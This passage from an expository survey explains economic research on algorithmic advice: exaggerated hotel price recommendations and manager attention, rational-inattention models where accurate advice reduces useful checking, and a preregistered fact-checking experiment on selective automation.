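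Now the company recommends €112 instead. If the manager takes this at face value, she expects to lose 12² = 144 units by doing nothing, so she accepts. The new price is €2 too high, which reduces the hotel's loss to 4 units, 96 less than before. The company is better off by those 96 units. The manager gains 96 units too, but her effort was 120 units, so she would have done better to ignore the recommendation.

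The manager won't keep taking such recommendations at face value. In the model's equilibrium, she knows how much the company exaggerates, so she reads €112 as €110. Accepting €112 would save her 96 units, which isn't enough to get her attention on a busy day, so she leaves the room's price unchanged. On a day when attention costs her 98 units, she would have accepted an honest €110, which saves 100, but she turns down €112. Once she expects the exaggeration, it slightly reduces the attention the company gets, because the one-click option has become worse.

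The company can't stop exaggerating its recommendations, because the manager doesn't see how it calculates them. If it switched to honest ones without telling her, she would still read €110 as about €108, and the room would seem less urgent to her. So the company exaggerates up to the point where the added harm from overshooting prices would equal the added benefit of getting her attention.

On a quiet day, when attention takes only 50 units of effort, the manager accepts €112 although she knows that €110 would be better. Typing in €110 would save another 4 units, but if typing takes more effort than that, she leaves the price at €112. The hotel then charges too much, even though she has understood the recommendation perfectly.

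### What managers did with the recommendations

The data cover nine hotels, eight of them in resorts, for about 14 months. They contain nearly six million daily records of prices and recommendations, and about 60,000 bookings. In conference slides on the same project, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) count more than 800,000 changes in recommendations and 130,000 changes in prices. The main analysis uses the two million records in which the price had matched the recommendation at the last update, so that any later gap reflects new information.

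Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed every seven days. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, a companion paper by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner on the same hotels, shows how much the managers' workload mattered. One manager made 47% of her price changes on Tuesdays and Saturdays and only 8% on Thursdays and Sundays, although the recommendations changed fairly evenly through the week. A manager at the median hotel would have to enter about 300 prices to update the next two months by hand. Managers often accepted a whole week of recommendations for a room type at once, and these batches account for 52% of all price changes.

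Large recommended changes got more attention. The chance that the manager changed the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last update, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. She copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of all price changes, and in 95% of those where it had moved by more than 10%. Standard models of advice, by contrast, predict that people follow extreme advice less. The effort of changing prices can explain the pattern, because a busy manager looks at a room only when the recommended change is large, and then prefers accepting the recommendation with a click to typing in a different price.

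The evidence of exaggeration comes from the prices that managers typed in themselves. On average, these moved by about 0.72% for every 1% that the software recommended. If managers had trusted the recommendations, and if what they knew had been as likely to raise the price as to lower it, the figure would have been 1%. Dividing 1 by 0.72 suggests that the company inflates its recommended changes by a factor of 1.39. But managers mostly type in a price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, so these cases make them look more distrustful than they are. After correcting for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.2 for all the hotels together. The separate estimates for each hotel imply factors from about 1.08 to 1.67.

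### Most of the loss comes from doing nothing

Garcia and colleagues measure results against a hotel that never changes its prices. The table shows the share of that hotel's mispricing loss that each arrangement would remove, with a range from the least successful of the nine hotels to the most successful.

| Who sets the prices | Loss removed |
|---|---|
| The manager without recommendations, after her costs | 0 to 0.4% |
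| The manager with recommendations, after her costs | 0.2 to 1.6% |
| The manager with recommendations, before her costs | 0.9 to 3.3% |
| The software, still exaggerating | 4 to 33% |
| The software, no longer exaggerating | 4 to 36% |

Recommendations help the manager, but a manager with recommendations still does much worse than the software alone. Exaggeration explains only a small part of this gap. In the example, overshooting the price lost 4 of the 100 units at stake, while leaving it unchanged lost all 100. Garcia and colleagues attribute about 80% of the gain from automation to more frequent price changes, 10% to unexaggerated recommendations and 10% to removing the effort of processing information.

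These percentages are relative reductions in losses, so 36% doesn't mean 36% more profit. They also don't show how many euros were involved.

### Other reasons for an extreme recommendation

Garcia and colleagues had no access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. But a manager who follows 72% of a recommended change reveals only what she believes about the recommendation, and she might be discounting honest advice, as people often do. Garcia and colleagues assume that managers' beliefs are correct, and they look for a level of exaggeration that the company could not profitably change. When they dropped the second condition and fitted only the managers' behaviour, they found somewhat less exaggeration, but largely in the same hotels. Managers therefore discount the advice roughly as much as they should if the company were exaggerating to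 get their attention, but this does not show that the company had that motive.

Software can also recommend changes that are too large on average by mistake, if it doesn't adjust forecasts based on noisy data towards "no change". Garcia and colleagues think this mistake is unlikely because it would be expensive when managers copy recommendations so often. They add that the gains from automation would be similar whether the exaggeration was accidental or deliberate. A company that exaggerated by mistake would only have to recalibrate its software, whereas one that did so deliberately would lose some of its customers' attention when it stopped, until they noticed the change.

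Two other explanations fit the data less well. One is that the company slants its recommendations in a single direction, too low if it cares about revenue and ignores costs, or too high if it wants its hotels to collude. But managers respond almost identically to rises and falls in the recommendation, and a one-point move either way makes a price change about 16% more likely. The other explanation is that the algorithm has less information than the manager. If so, it should adopt her price once she enters it. It usually changed its recommendation the next day, but only 13% of those changes matched her price.

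### What the estimate of full automation assumes

In the model, the gain from full automation equals the share of the variation in best prices that is captured by the algorithm's information. The estimates for all hotels together put this share at about 31%, although the paper's text gives it as less than 20%. The study infers the best prices, which nobody observed, from the prices that managers typed in, assuming those prices were right.

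The main study finds that most of what determines the best price is known only to the manager, but the companion paper, to estimate how guests respond to prices, assumes that the company already has all the information about demand that the manager has. Both can be true if what only managers know is mainly about things other than demand, such as the absent chef, but it is hard to see why these would account for two thirds of the variation. If managers know less than the main study estimates, the case for automation is stronger.

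The model also assumes that each day's price is a separate decision. Managers change a price on about 4% of days, and the model counts the benefit of their better price only on those days, although a new price typically lasts about a month. The 1% to 3% in the table is therefore probably too low. Garcia and colleagues leave a fully dynamic model to later research.

The results for single hotels are also fragile. Automation removes 16.5% of the loss at one resort hotel under the main method and 6.6% under the alternative one. (Across the nine hotels the range is more stable, and a July 2022 draft by Garcia and colleagues already put it at 8% to 35%.)

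The estimate also leaves out how competing hotels would react. Garcia and colleagues expect these reactions to increase the gain, because prices across the market would follow demand more closely. A laboratory experiment suggests that competitors' reactions could also reduce it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants run competing firms, some with access to an algorithm that keeps prices high when it plays against itself. Participants used the algorithm more when they could override it. By the last round of games, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it, partly because participants undercut the algorithm's prices.

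Field experiments in other industries give a more mixed picture of automation. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* reports on an aluminium retailer that showed its salespeople prices from a model of their own past behaviour. Profits on those quotes rose by 11%, but the salespeople did better than the model on unusual or complex quotes, so the study proposes dividing quotes between the salespeople and the model. At an American car-parts chain, letting people adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. That gain came mostly from high-margin products and products with little sales history. The hotel study compares the present arrangement only with automating every price, so it doesn't estimate what would happen if the software priced routine nights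 and the manager priced only those where she was likely to know something the software didn't.

### From prices to yes-or-no decisions

Garcia and colleagues expect the same conflict wherever keeping the status quo is easy and departing from it takes effort, and they mention diagnosis, parole and restocking. But unlike a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, a price can be slightly wrong and lose only a little money. The manager can also undo a constant exaggeration by dividing by 1.2, so she loses none of the algorithm's information, whereas the bank clerk had no similar way to undo the vendor's labels.

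The direction of the slant may change too. A recommendation far from the current price gets the manager's attention, but the caseworker described earlier reviews claims only when her posterior is between 0.17 and 0.83. If a provider inflated a score of 0.7 by a fifth, to 0.84, and she believed it, she would refuse the claim without a review. To get her to review it, the provider would have to make the claim look more uncertain. Exaggeration would work only if she paid claims by default and needed a strong reason to open a file.

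*Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) studies a choice closer to hers, in which a platform recommends a product and consumers can accept it, reject it or make the effort to check its quality. The platform earns more from that product than from the alternative, so it has a commercial motive that the hotel software company lacks, and it would rather consumers didn't check. As with the hotels, people who find checking difficult end up acting on slanted advice. If the platform cannot commit to a policy, making checking easier never leads to more false recommendations. If it can commit, easier checking sometimes leads to more of them, for example when the audience mixes sophisticated and naive consumers. The platform can no longer sway the consumers who now check, so it may have less reason to be careful about the rest.

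## A treatment decision: accurate advice that stops useful checking

Advice can make decisions worse even when nobody has slanted it. In Chen and colleagues' model, an algorithm sends an undistorted signal whose reliability everyone knows. The decision maker updates her belief correctly, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. In their main example, software correctly identifies every severe case for a physician, but her treatment decisions get worse.

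The caseworker whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% had to spend a fixed amount of effort on each review. The physician's effort depends only on how much she learns, so the harm in her case has a different source.

### Paying by the amount learned

Chen and colleagues build on rational inattention, a theory that goes back to work by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003. Its premise, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain, is that people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines matter and may look only at those. In the purest version of the theory she can get any kind of signal she likes, including one that is sharp about bad candidates and vague about good ones, and she pays according to how much uncertainty it removes:

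cost of a review = U(belief before) − average of U(belief after).

U measures uncertainty, and the formula averages over the beliefs she might end up with because she doesn't know in advance what she'll find. If U is Shannon entropy multiplied by a positive constant, the cost is a fixed amount per bit, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Chen and colleagues allow any U that is continuous and concave (its graph never bends upwards), which ensures that no review has a negative cost.

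They judge outcomes by *decision value*, the average payoff from the final decisions before subtracting the cost of reviews. When a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, decision value equals gross accuracy.

### When advice can never hurt

Let G(p) be the decision value that someone reaches if she starts from belief p and reviews as much as she finds worthwhile. Advice moves her to one of several new beliefs, which must average to p, as the judge's did in the prosecutor example. With advice, she gets on average the mean of G over those beliefs, so advice hurts if this mean is below G(p), the value she gets without advice.

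This leads almost directly to Chen and colleagues' criterion, that advice can never lower decision value, whatever the starting belief, if and only if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If such a line does pass below the graph, advice with two messages, one leading to the belief at each end of the line, lowers decision value for someone whose starting belief is where the line is below the graph.

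Without reviews, G would always be convex, because each action's expected payoff is a straight line in her belief and she picks the action whose line is highest. Reviews can make G non-convex because she chooses them for their net value, while G leaves out their cost to her.

### Why two states are safe

Suppose the caseworker from the benefits office can now gather information, and each bit takes effort worth 0.235 of a correct decision. She then investigates until she is 95% sure that the claim is eligible, or 95% sure that it isn't. A score that raises her starting belief that the claim is eligible from 0.5 to 0.85 leaves her less to investigate, but she still stops at the same level of certainty. She therefore gets 95% of decisions right from any starting belief between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range she decides at once and is right even more often. The graph of her accuracy against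 her starting belief is flat in the middle and rises at each end, so it is convex. Advice that keeps her starting belief within the flat range saves her work, and advice that moves it outside that range also makes her more accurate.

This is an instance of Chen and colleagues' two-state guarantee, which holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and any U in their family. With two states, every belief is a point on a line, which divides into stretches where she acts at once and stretches where she reviews. Wherever she starts within a reviewing stretch, her best plan is to review until her belief reaches one of its two ends. Across that stretch, G is therefore the straight line between its values at the ends. Replacing part of a convex curve with a straight line between two of its points leaves it convex.

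In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) give the intuition that when there are two possible states, information has only one use, telling them apart, so nobody can misuse it. With three states, a person also has to choose which states to try to tell apart, and advice can change that choice.

The result generalises an earlier one from *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024), which studied two states, two answers and an entropy cost. The paper found that accurate but incomplete input from a machine always improves overall accuracy, although it can increase one type of error. Under the paper's formulas, that increase can be large. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and gathering information takes so much effort that a physician stops investigating once she is 73% sure. On her own, she wrongly diagnoses 18 healthy patients and misses 251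 ill ones. A machine then correctly clears 571 of the healthy patients, which leaves 429, of whom 70% are ill. She now misses only 8 ill patients but wrongly diagnoses 108 healthy ones. Her total errors fall by more than half, but she wrongly diagnoses six times as many healthy patients.

### A small startup cost removes the guarantee

In Chen and colleagues' model, learning very little has a very small cost. A startup cost doesn't shrink when someone learns less, and no choice of U can reproduce it, so the two-state guarantee doesn't cover it.

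With the earlier flat fee of 0.12, the caseworker's accuracy drops suddenly from 95% to 83% at the edge of her review region, so its graph cannot be convex. The drop equals the fee because, at the edge, the extra accuracy is worth exactly the fee to her.

A much smaller startup cost is enough if she also incurs a cost for each bit of information. The table keeps the cost per bit at 0.235 and adds a startup cost of 0.025, a fortieth of the value of a correct decision.

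| Startup cost | Scores shown, in equal numbers | Gross accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% | 0.78 |
| None | 0.15 or 0.85 | 95% | 0.87 |
| 0.025 | None | 95% | 0.76 |
| 0.025 | 0.15 or 0.85 | 85% | 0.85 |

At 0.85, investigating until she is 95% sure would raise her accuracy by 0.10 and cost her 0.076 in information. The net gain of 0.024 is slightly less than the 0.025 cost of opening the file, so she leaves it closed, and her accuracy is ten percentage points lower than if opening it were free. Any startup cost, however small, creates a drop like this somewhere. The drop is larger than the startup cost because she also saves what she would have spent on information.

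Boyacı and colleagues construct a similar case in their electronic companion but draw the opposite lesson. A person can run tests that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.1 each. Starting from even odds, she runs one test and is right 70% of the time. If she first gets free information from a machine, it rules out one state in a sixth of cases and otherwise raises that state's probability to 0.6. She then stops testing, and her accuracy falls to 66.7%. (At exactly 0.6 she is indifferent about testing, but at 0.61, where she clearly prefers to stop, her accuracy is still only 68%.) They consider a model "not credible, at least in our view" if free and perfectly accurate information makes people less accurate in it, and they give this as a reason to prefer rational inattention.

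But the person in their example is acting reasonably. Her net value rises from 0.6 to 0.667 because she no longer pays for a test that had become barely worthwhile. Whether real reviewers stop checking in this way depends on the kind of information they need. Maćkowiak and colleagues think rational inattention fits best where people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and have plenty of information available. For a prospector who must drill a test well to find out if there is oil, they recommend a model with a fixed cost of observation, much like the caseworker's startup cost.

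### A flag for the severe cases

With three states, advice can do harm even without a startup cost. Chen and colleagues imagine a physician deciding whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild, severe or contraindicated for treatment. Treatment has a payoff of 1 in mild cases, 3 in severe cases and −3 in contraindicated cases, while leaving the patient untreated always has a payoff of 0. The physician initially assigns probabilities of 0.3 to mild, 0.6 to contraindicated and 0.1 to severe. She can gather diagnostic information, which reduces her payoff by about 0.69 per bit.

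If she had to act immediately, she would treat nobody, because treating an average patient has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2. Instead, she runs tests, which are far from perfect because perfect ones would cost too much. Then she gains access to software that flags every severe case and makes no mistakes.

| Of 1,000 patients | Number | Payoff from treatment | Treated without the flag | Treated with the flag |
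|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

| Average per patient | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Decision value | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

With the flag, the physician catches the 14 severe patients she used to miss and no longer harms the 9 she used to harm. But she also stops testing everyone else, so 133 mild patients no longer get a treatment that would have helped them. Decision value falls by 17.6%.

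She stops testing patients without a flag because the expected gain no longer justifies the cost. Such a patient has a one-in-three chance of being mild and is otherwise contraindicated. A test that settled which it is would gain 0.33 on average and cost 0.64. A rougher test would cost less but find fewer of the mild cases, and Chen and colleagues verify that no test is worth its cost. Before the software arrived, the same patient might have been severe, with a payoff of 3 at stake. That possibility made testing worthwhile, and the tests also found many of the mild cases.

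Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. They show that it still occurs when the numbers change slightly, but the size of the loss depends on the price of information they chose for the example. If the hospital covered about a fifth of the cost of testing unflagged patients, the physician would test enough of them to restore decision value to 0.364.

The entropy cost is also a strong assumption in medicine, because it depends only on how likely each condition is, not on how hard the conditions are to tell apart. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention experiments in which people estimating numbers of balls find it much harder to distinguish 49 from 51 than 10 from 90, although the entropy cost is the same for both tasks. If the contraindication were an allergy noted in the patient's record, the physician could check for it in a minute and would presumably keep doing so after the flag.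 The example is more convincing when telling mild cases from contraindicated ones takes a real investigation.

A hospital that cared only about its patients' treatment, and not about the physician's effort, would do better to hide this flag than to show it. Lipnowski and colleagues study such well-meaning advisers. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam on which the answers are "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student gets partial credit for coming close. When attention takes the student fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false statements as uncertain. When it takes more effort, she should emphasise only one side of the uncertain ones. Either way, the student learns more of what matters for the exam than he would if she disclosed everything. In the treatment example, hiding the flag would mean leaving 14 severe patients untreated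 whom the software had already found. Few hospitals could defend that, so paying for the tests seems a better remedy.

The physician's net value rises by 0.18, and Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers it under an entropy cost. Advice can lower it under some other costs, even though she could always ignore the advice and run the same tests as before. This is because, in their family of cost functions, the cost of a test depends on her belief before the test. With entropy, the same test costs no more on average after advice than before it, but some other measures of uncertainty lack this property. In a variant of the treatment example with a different starting belief, different advice and a quadratic measure, advice lowers decision value from 1.11 to 0.86 and net value from 0.63 to 0.50.

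### A routine category that draws attention away

In the second example, the decision maker keeps reviewing after the advice but looks for different things. A triage nurse sorts cases into one routine category and three serious ones. A correct answer is worth 5 for a routine case and 30 for a serious one, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. At the start, 62% of cases are routine and the rest are split equally among the serious categories.

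Without advice, the nurse never answers "routine", because even a blind guess at one serious category is worth 3.8 on average, against 3.1 for always answering "routine". She therefore spends all her effort on telling the serious categories apart. The advice sorts cases into two groups. In the larger group, which contains four fifths of the cases, 70% are routine, compared with 30% in the smaller group.

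| Of 1,000 cases | Number | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 380 | 153 | 72 |
| Routine | 620 | 0 | 480 |

In the larger group, "routine" is now the best guess. The nurse answers "routine" 85% of the time, spends less than a quarter of her former effort on each case, and misses most of the serious cases that remain there. In the smaller group, she works the same way as before but puts in more effort. Decision value falls from 4.594 to 4.567, while her net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349.

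The fall is only 0.6%, and it requires an extreme information cost of 69 per bit, more than twice the reward for getting a serious case right. More striking is that the nurse recognises fewer than half as many serious cases as before, even though the share of correct answers rises from 15% to 55%. A manager who counted only correct answers would call the advice a great success. Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy in each category and how advice changes the follow-up work on it.

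They also derive a test for when this can happen under an entropy cost. When a category becomes likely enough for the decision maker to start considering it, the test compares the value it adds with the value lost on the categories she was already considering. For the routine category, the value added is 102.5 per unit of probability and the value lost is 103.7, so it narrowly fails the test. When every category has the same stakes, advice never lowers decision value, however many categories there are. When stakes are unequal, advice can lower decision value only if there are at least four categories. The treatment example needs only three states because its payoffs have a different form. One action suits two of the states, and the wrong action can do more harm in one state than in another.

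Both examples compare a person with advice to the same person without it. The algorithm's performance is still a floor here, so neither the physician nor the nurse does worse than the algorithm would have done alone. The physician with the flag gets 0.300, exactly what the software would get by treating the flagged patients. The nurse gets 4.567, while software that gave the best answer for each of her two groups would get 4.2. Chen and colleagues' results therefore explain how accurate advice can take away some of what people contributed on their own, but not why people with advice so often do worse than the AI alone in experiments.

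### Advice that is more informative or easier to read

The treatment example also shows how more informative advice can first hurt and then help. Suppose the hospital switches on the flag for a random half of its patients, and the physician knows which half. Average decision value falls from 0.364 to 0.332, and it falls to 0.300 if the flag is on for everyone. The hospital then buys software that gives a full and correct diagnosis, and extends it to a growing share of patients. The physician makes the right treatment decision for each patient with a full diagnosis, which is worth 0.6 on average. Average decision value rises as that share grows, and passes its original 0.364 once about 21% of patients get the full diagnosis.

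Chen and colleagues use the same construction to prove their general result. They mix no advice with harmful advice, and then harmful advice with the truth. The result doesn't mean that every algorithm must pass through a bad stage as it improves.

Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision value. In an extension of the model, interpreting the advice takes effort, as does investigating the case. If interpreting a bit of advice takes more effort than a bit of investigation, the decision maker doesn't read the advice. A physician with a flag that hard to read would keep testing, and decision value would stay at 0.364. If the hospital made the flag effortless to read, she would read it and stop testing, and decision value would drop to 0.300.

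Decision value can be lowest when advice takes a moderate amount of effort to read. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, there are three states in a row, and an answer one step away from the truth still earns most of the payoff. Decision value is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when the advice takes no effort to read. As reading takes more effort, decision value first falls to 3.45, because the decision maker takes in less of the advice but still learns enough from it to cut back her own investigation. Decision value returns to 3.71 only when reading takes so much effort that the advice no longer leads her to investigate less.

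## Fact-checking: an experiment that measures when people should decide

Chen and colleagues' results depend on the shape of a curve that gives a person's accuracy at each starting belief. They derive this curve from an assumed cost of information, but a designer with enough data can measure such a curve instead. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 1,501 people check facts while seeing an algorithm's score. They counted how often people were right at each score, worked out which statements people should decide, and then tested the answer on 2,000 other people.

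### One curve is enough to choose a policy

The score is the estimated probability that a statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person who sees a calibrated score of x classifies the statement correctly. V reflects everything she does after seeing the score, including how long she searches and how much she trusts it. A designer who only wants correct answers doesn't need to know why V is high or low at a given score.

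The algorithm alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the best accuracy available at a score of x, without hiding anything, is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

Where V(x) is at least max(x, 1 − x), a person should see the score and decide. Everywhere else, the algorithm should decide alone.

Pooling scores can help only where V is not convex, as with the caseworker with the flat review fee. If an office gave her the same label for scores of 0.15 and 0.85, her estimate would return to 0.5, where she reviews, and her accuracy would rise from 85% to 95%. If V is convex, pooling never adds correct answers, so people should see the exact score on every case they decide.

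The designer can estimate V with data from a single policy, full disclosure. Once people have judged statements at every score under that policy, the designer can predict their accuracy under any rule for labelling and automating. Testing every rule would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

The method also works for aims other than accuracy. From the same data, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how often people agree with the algorithm at each score. That curve is not convex, and a provider that wanted agreement would do best to send only two messages, one for scores up to about 0.52 and one for higher scores. A vendor paid for agreement would therefore hide detail that a vendor paid for correct answers would show.

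### What the method assumes

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on her posterior, not on the wording of the advice or the mix of scores behind it. For example, if a label covers equal numbers of statements scored 0.5 and 0.9, the method assumes that people are as accurate on them as on statements that all score 0.7.

This holds even if people aren't rational, as long as their response depends only on the posterior. They may search less when the score indicates high confidence, or always give the score too little weight.

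The assumption fails when people know much the same things as the algorithm. Suppose a person has exactly the algorithm's information. If every statement in a batch scores 0.5, she can only guess, so she is right half the time. If half the statements score 0 and half score 1, and she is told only that half are true, she is right every time because she already knows which ones are true. Her accuracy differs between the two batches even though her posterior from the advice is 0.5 in both.

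In the experiment, the judgements people made without seeing the algorithm's score were only weakly correlated with it (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones). *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper on overlapping evidence, criticises the method for leaving out such dependence. The experiment can't show whether that criticism holds in settings where people and the algorithm rely on the same facts.

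### Statements, scores and payments

The statements came from a public database described in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Annotators wrote them from passages and tables in Wikipedia. Other annotators then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each statement as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. One statement, for example, names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown* and lists the pen names of the author whose story he adapted. Agarwal and colleagues removed the unsettled statements, those with spelling or grammar mistakes, and a few whose truth changes over time. This cut the database from about 79,000 statements to 41,969, of which 65.4% are true.

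The scores came from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, which had no internet access. Agarwal and colleagues asked it whether each statement was true or false, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. To calibrate these raw scores, they sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

Participants came from an online panel and roughly matched the American adult population. They saw a statement, a score and a link to a Google search, and used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true. Anything above 50% counted as an answer of "true". Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances of winning another $20 in a lottery. Participants learned the right answer after every statement.

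In the first stage, in July 2024, each participant judged 30 statements with the exact score in view, which gave 45,030 judgements. In the second stage, in September, each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. Agarwal and colleagues had published the two-stage design in advance, in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In August, after the first stage, they added the five policies and their cut-offs to that plan, so they could not choose the policies to fit the second-stage results.

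### People do better only where the algorithm is unsure

In the first stage, people who saw the score were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the algorithm's 73.3% on its own. But people and the algorithm did well on different statements. At a score of 0.5, where the algorithm does no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. At 0.81, they were right about 79% of the time, although they could have reached 81% by copying the algorithm. People were more accurate than the algorithm for scores between about 0.33 and 0.69, and less accurate outside that range.

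Participants saw the exact score and earned the same for either kind of correct answer. The guarantee described at the start implies that they weighed the evidence badly when the score indicated high confidence.

The measured curve was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. The best policy is therefore to automate decisions on statements that score below 0.33 or above 0.69 and to show people the exact score for the rest, which make up a little under half of the total.

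Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy against four others. One also automates confident cases, but for the remaining statements, which score from 0.40 to 0.67, people see no individual scores and learn only that 57% are true. In the other three policies, people decide every case. In the first of these they see the exact score, and in the second only the overall share of true statements. In the third they see one of three numbers (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81), a signal that Agarwal and colleagues call a stoplight.

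| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People with the three-value signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Confident cases automated, people without the score on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Confident cases automated, people with the score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
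| Algorithm alone | n/a | 73.3% | 0 |

(The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.)

The best selective automation policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the algorithm alone and 6 points more accurate than people alone. When people made every decision themselves but could see the score, they did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The gain from selective automation came from choosing which statements to send to people. Showing people the score on those statements added only 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People's accuracy barely changes between scores of 0.33 and 0.69, so knowing where in that range a statement falls doesn't help them much.

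The three-value signal did as well as the exact score for a related reason. V is close to three straight lines joined end to end, and replacing the scores within any one line by their average loses nothing. In the lending experiment described in the next section, coarse advice corrected a bias.

The people who worked alone were not very good at the task. Someone who answered "true" every time would have been right 65.4% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less than this group.

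All these comparisons measure accuracy without accounting for the effort people spend, but Agarwal and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of it. On a hundred statements, the best policy uses 33 minutes of people's time and produces 1.6 more correct answers than the algorithm alone, or about 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. That might be worthwhile for a newspaper about to print an accusation, but probably not for a platform that checks millions of posts a day.

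### Where the predictions missed

All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The three-value signal was the toughest test because it showed people numbers that differed from the actual scores. Algorithmic triage, a common method for dividing cases between people and algorithms, assumes that people will be as accurate on each group of cases as they are without advice. Without advice, people were right on 61% of the statements that scored below 0.40, so triage would predict 61% for that group. But people changed their answers when they learned that only 24% of these statements were true, and V correctly predicted that they would be right 73% of the time.

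The clearest departure from the assumption was that people working alone did 1.6 points better than V predicted. The prediction used their accuracy on statements that score about 0.65, the overall share of true ones, but the statements they judged had a mixture of confident and uncertain scores that averaged 0.65. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements on which the algorithm is confident are also somewhat easier for people, which would make the mixture easier than statements that all score about 0.65. Because people did better than predicted without the score, showing it to them raised their accuracy by little more than half of what the curve predicted.

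This error probably doesn't change which policy is best. When people see no scores, easy statements make them more accurate, but hiding the scores would be worthwhile only if full disclosure did worse than pooling, and nothing in the data suggests that it does.

People with the exact score also did 1.2 points worse in the second stage than in the first, but that is not evidence for or against the assumption, because the policy was the same both times. Second-stage participants worked faster and had more statements to get through, which may explain the difference.

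### Too much faith in their own evidence

People can underuse a score because they distrust it or because they trust their own evidence too much. To tell these causes apart, Agarwal and colleagues first had to measure how good people's own evidence was. Participants who worked alone all had the same information from the algorithm, so differences between their answers reflected what they knew or had found. The share of true statements among those given a particular answer shows how strong the evidence behind that answer actually was.

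Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how this evidence would be distributed among people who saw the score, allowing for changes in how much they searched. They matched that distribution to those people's answers to infer how people combined their own evidence with the score, then compared this with the correct way to combine them.

Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the algorithm would raise it by 0.1. Perfect reasoning would raise it by 2.2 points.

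To see how the two mistakes differ, suppose that true and false statements are equally common and that a statement scores 0.25. A participant finds evidence that, by itself, makes the statement 70% likely to be true. Her evidence favours "true" by 7 to 3, while the score favours "false" by 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 7 to 9 that the statement is true, a probability of 0.44, so she should answer "false".

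In a simplified version of the estimates, participants raise the odds from their own evidence to the power of 1.6 and the odds from the score to the power of 0.8. Correct reasoning would use a power of 1 for both. The participant therefore arrives at a probability of 0.62 and answers "true". If she gave the score its full weight but still overrated her own evidence, she would arrive at 0.56 and give the same answer. If she corrected only her overconfidence, she would arrive at 0.49 and answer "false".

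People were also overconfident in their raw answers. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false.

The split between the two mistakes is less certain than the main results, because Agarwal and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and it assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way. An earlier study of radiologists, covered later, found neglect of the AI but no overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

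### Less searching, but little harm from it

People also put in less effort when the score indicated high confidence, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. This is understandable given the payments. At a score of 0.95, even a perfect check raises the expected payment for a correct answer by less than 2 cents, compared with 17.5 cents at 0.5 (the lottery adds a little to both).

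Unlike in the caseworker example, this did little damage. Among statements that scored below 0.25, people's own evidence would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often when they were shown the score. Across all statements, the drop was about 0.1 points. The caseworker had given up a review that was right 95% of the time, whereas these participants cut back on searches that were never very reliable. An office with expert reviewers could have a very different curve. Agarwal and colleagues mention a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters became more accurate when they got a less precise AI signal, because they put in more effort. In a case like that, the method used by Agarwal and colleagues would recommend hiding some of the score.

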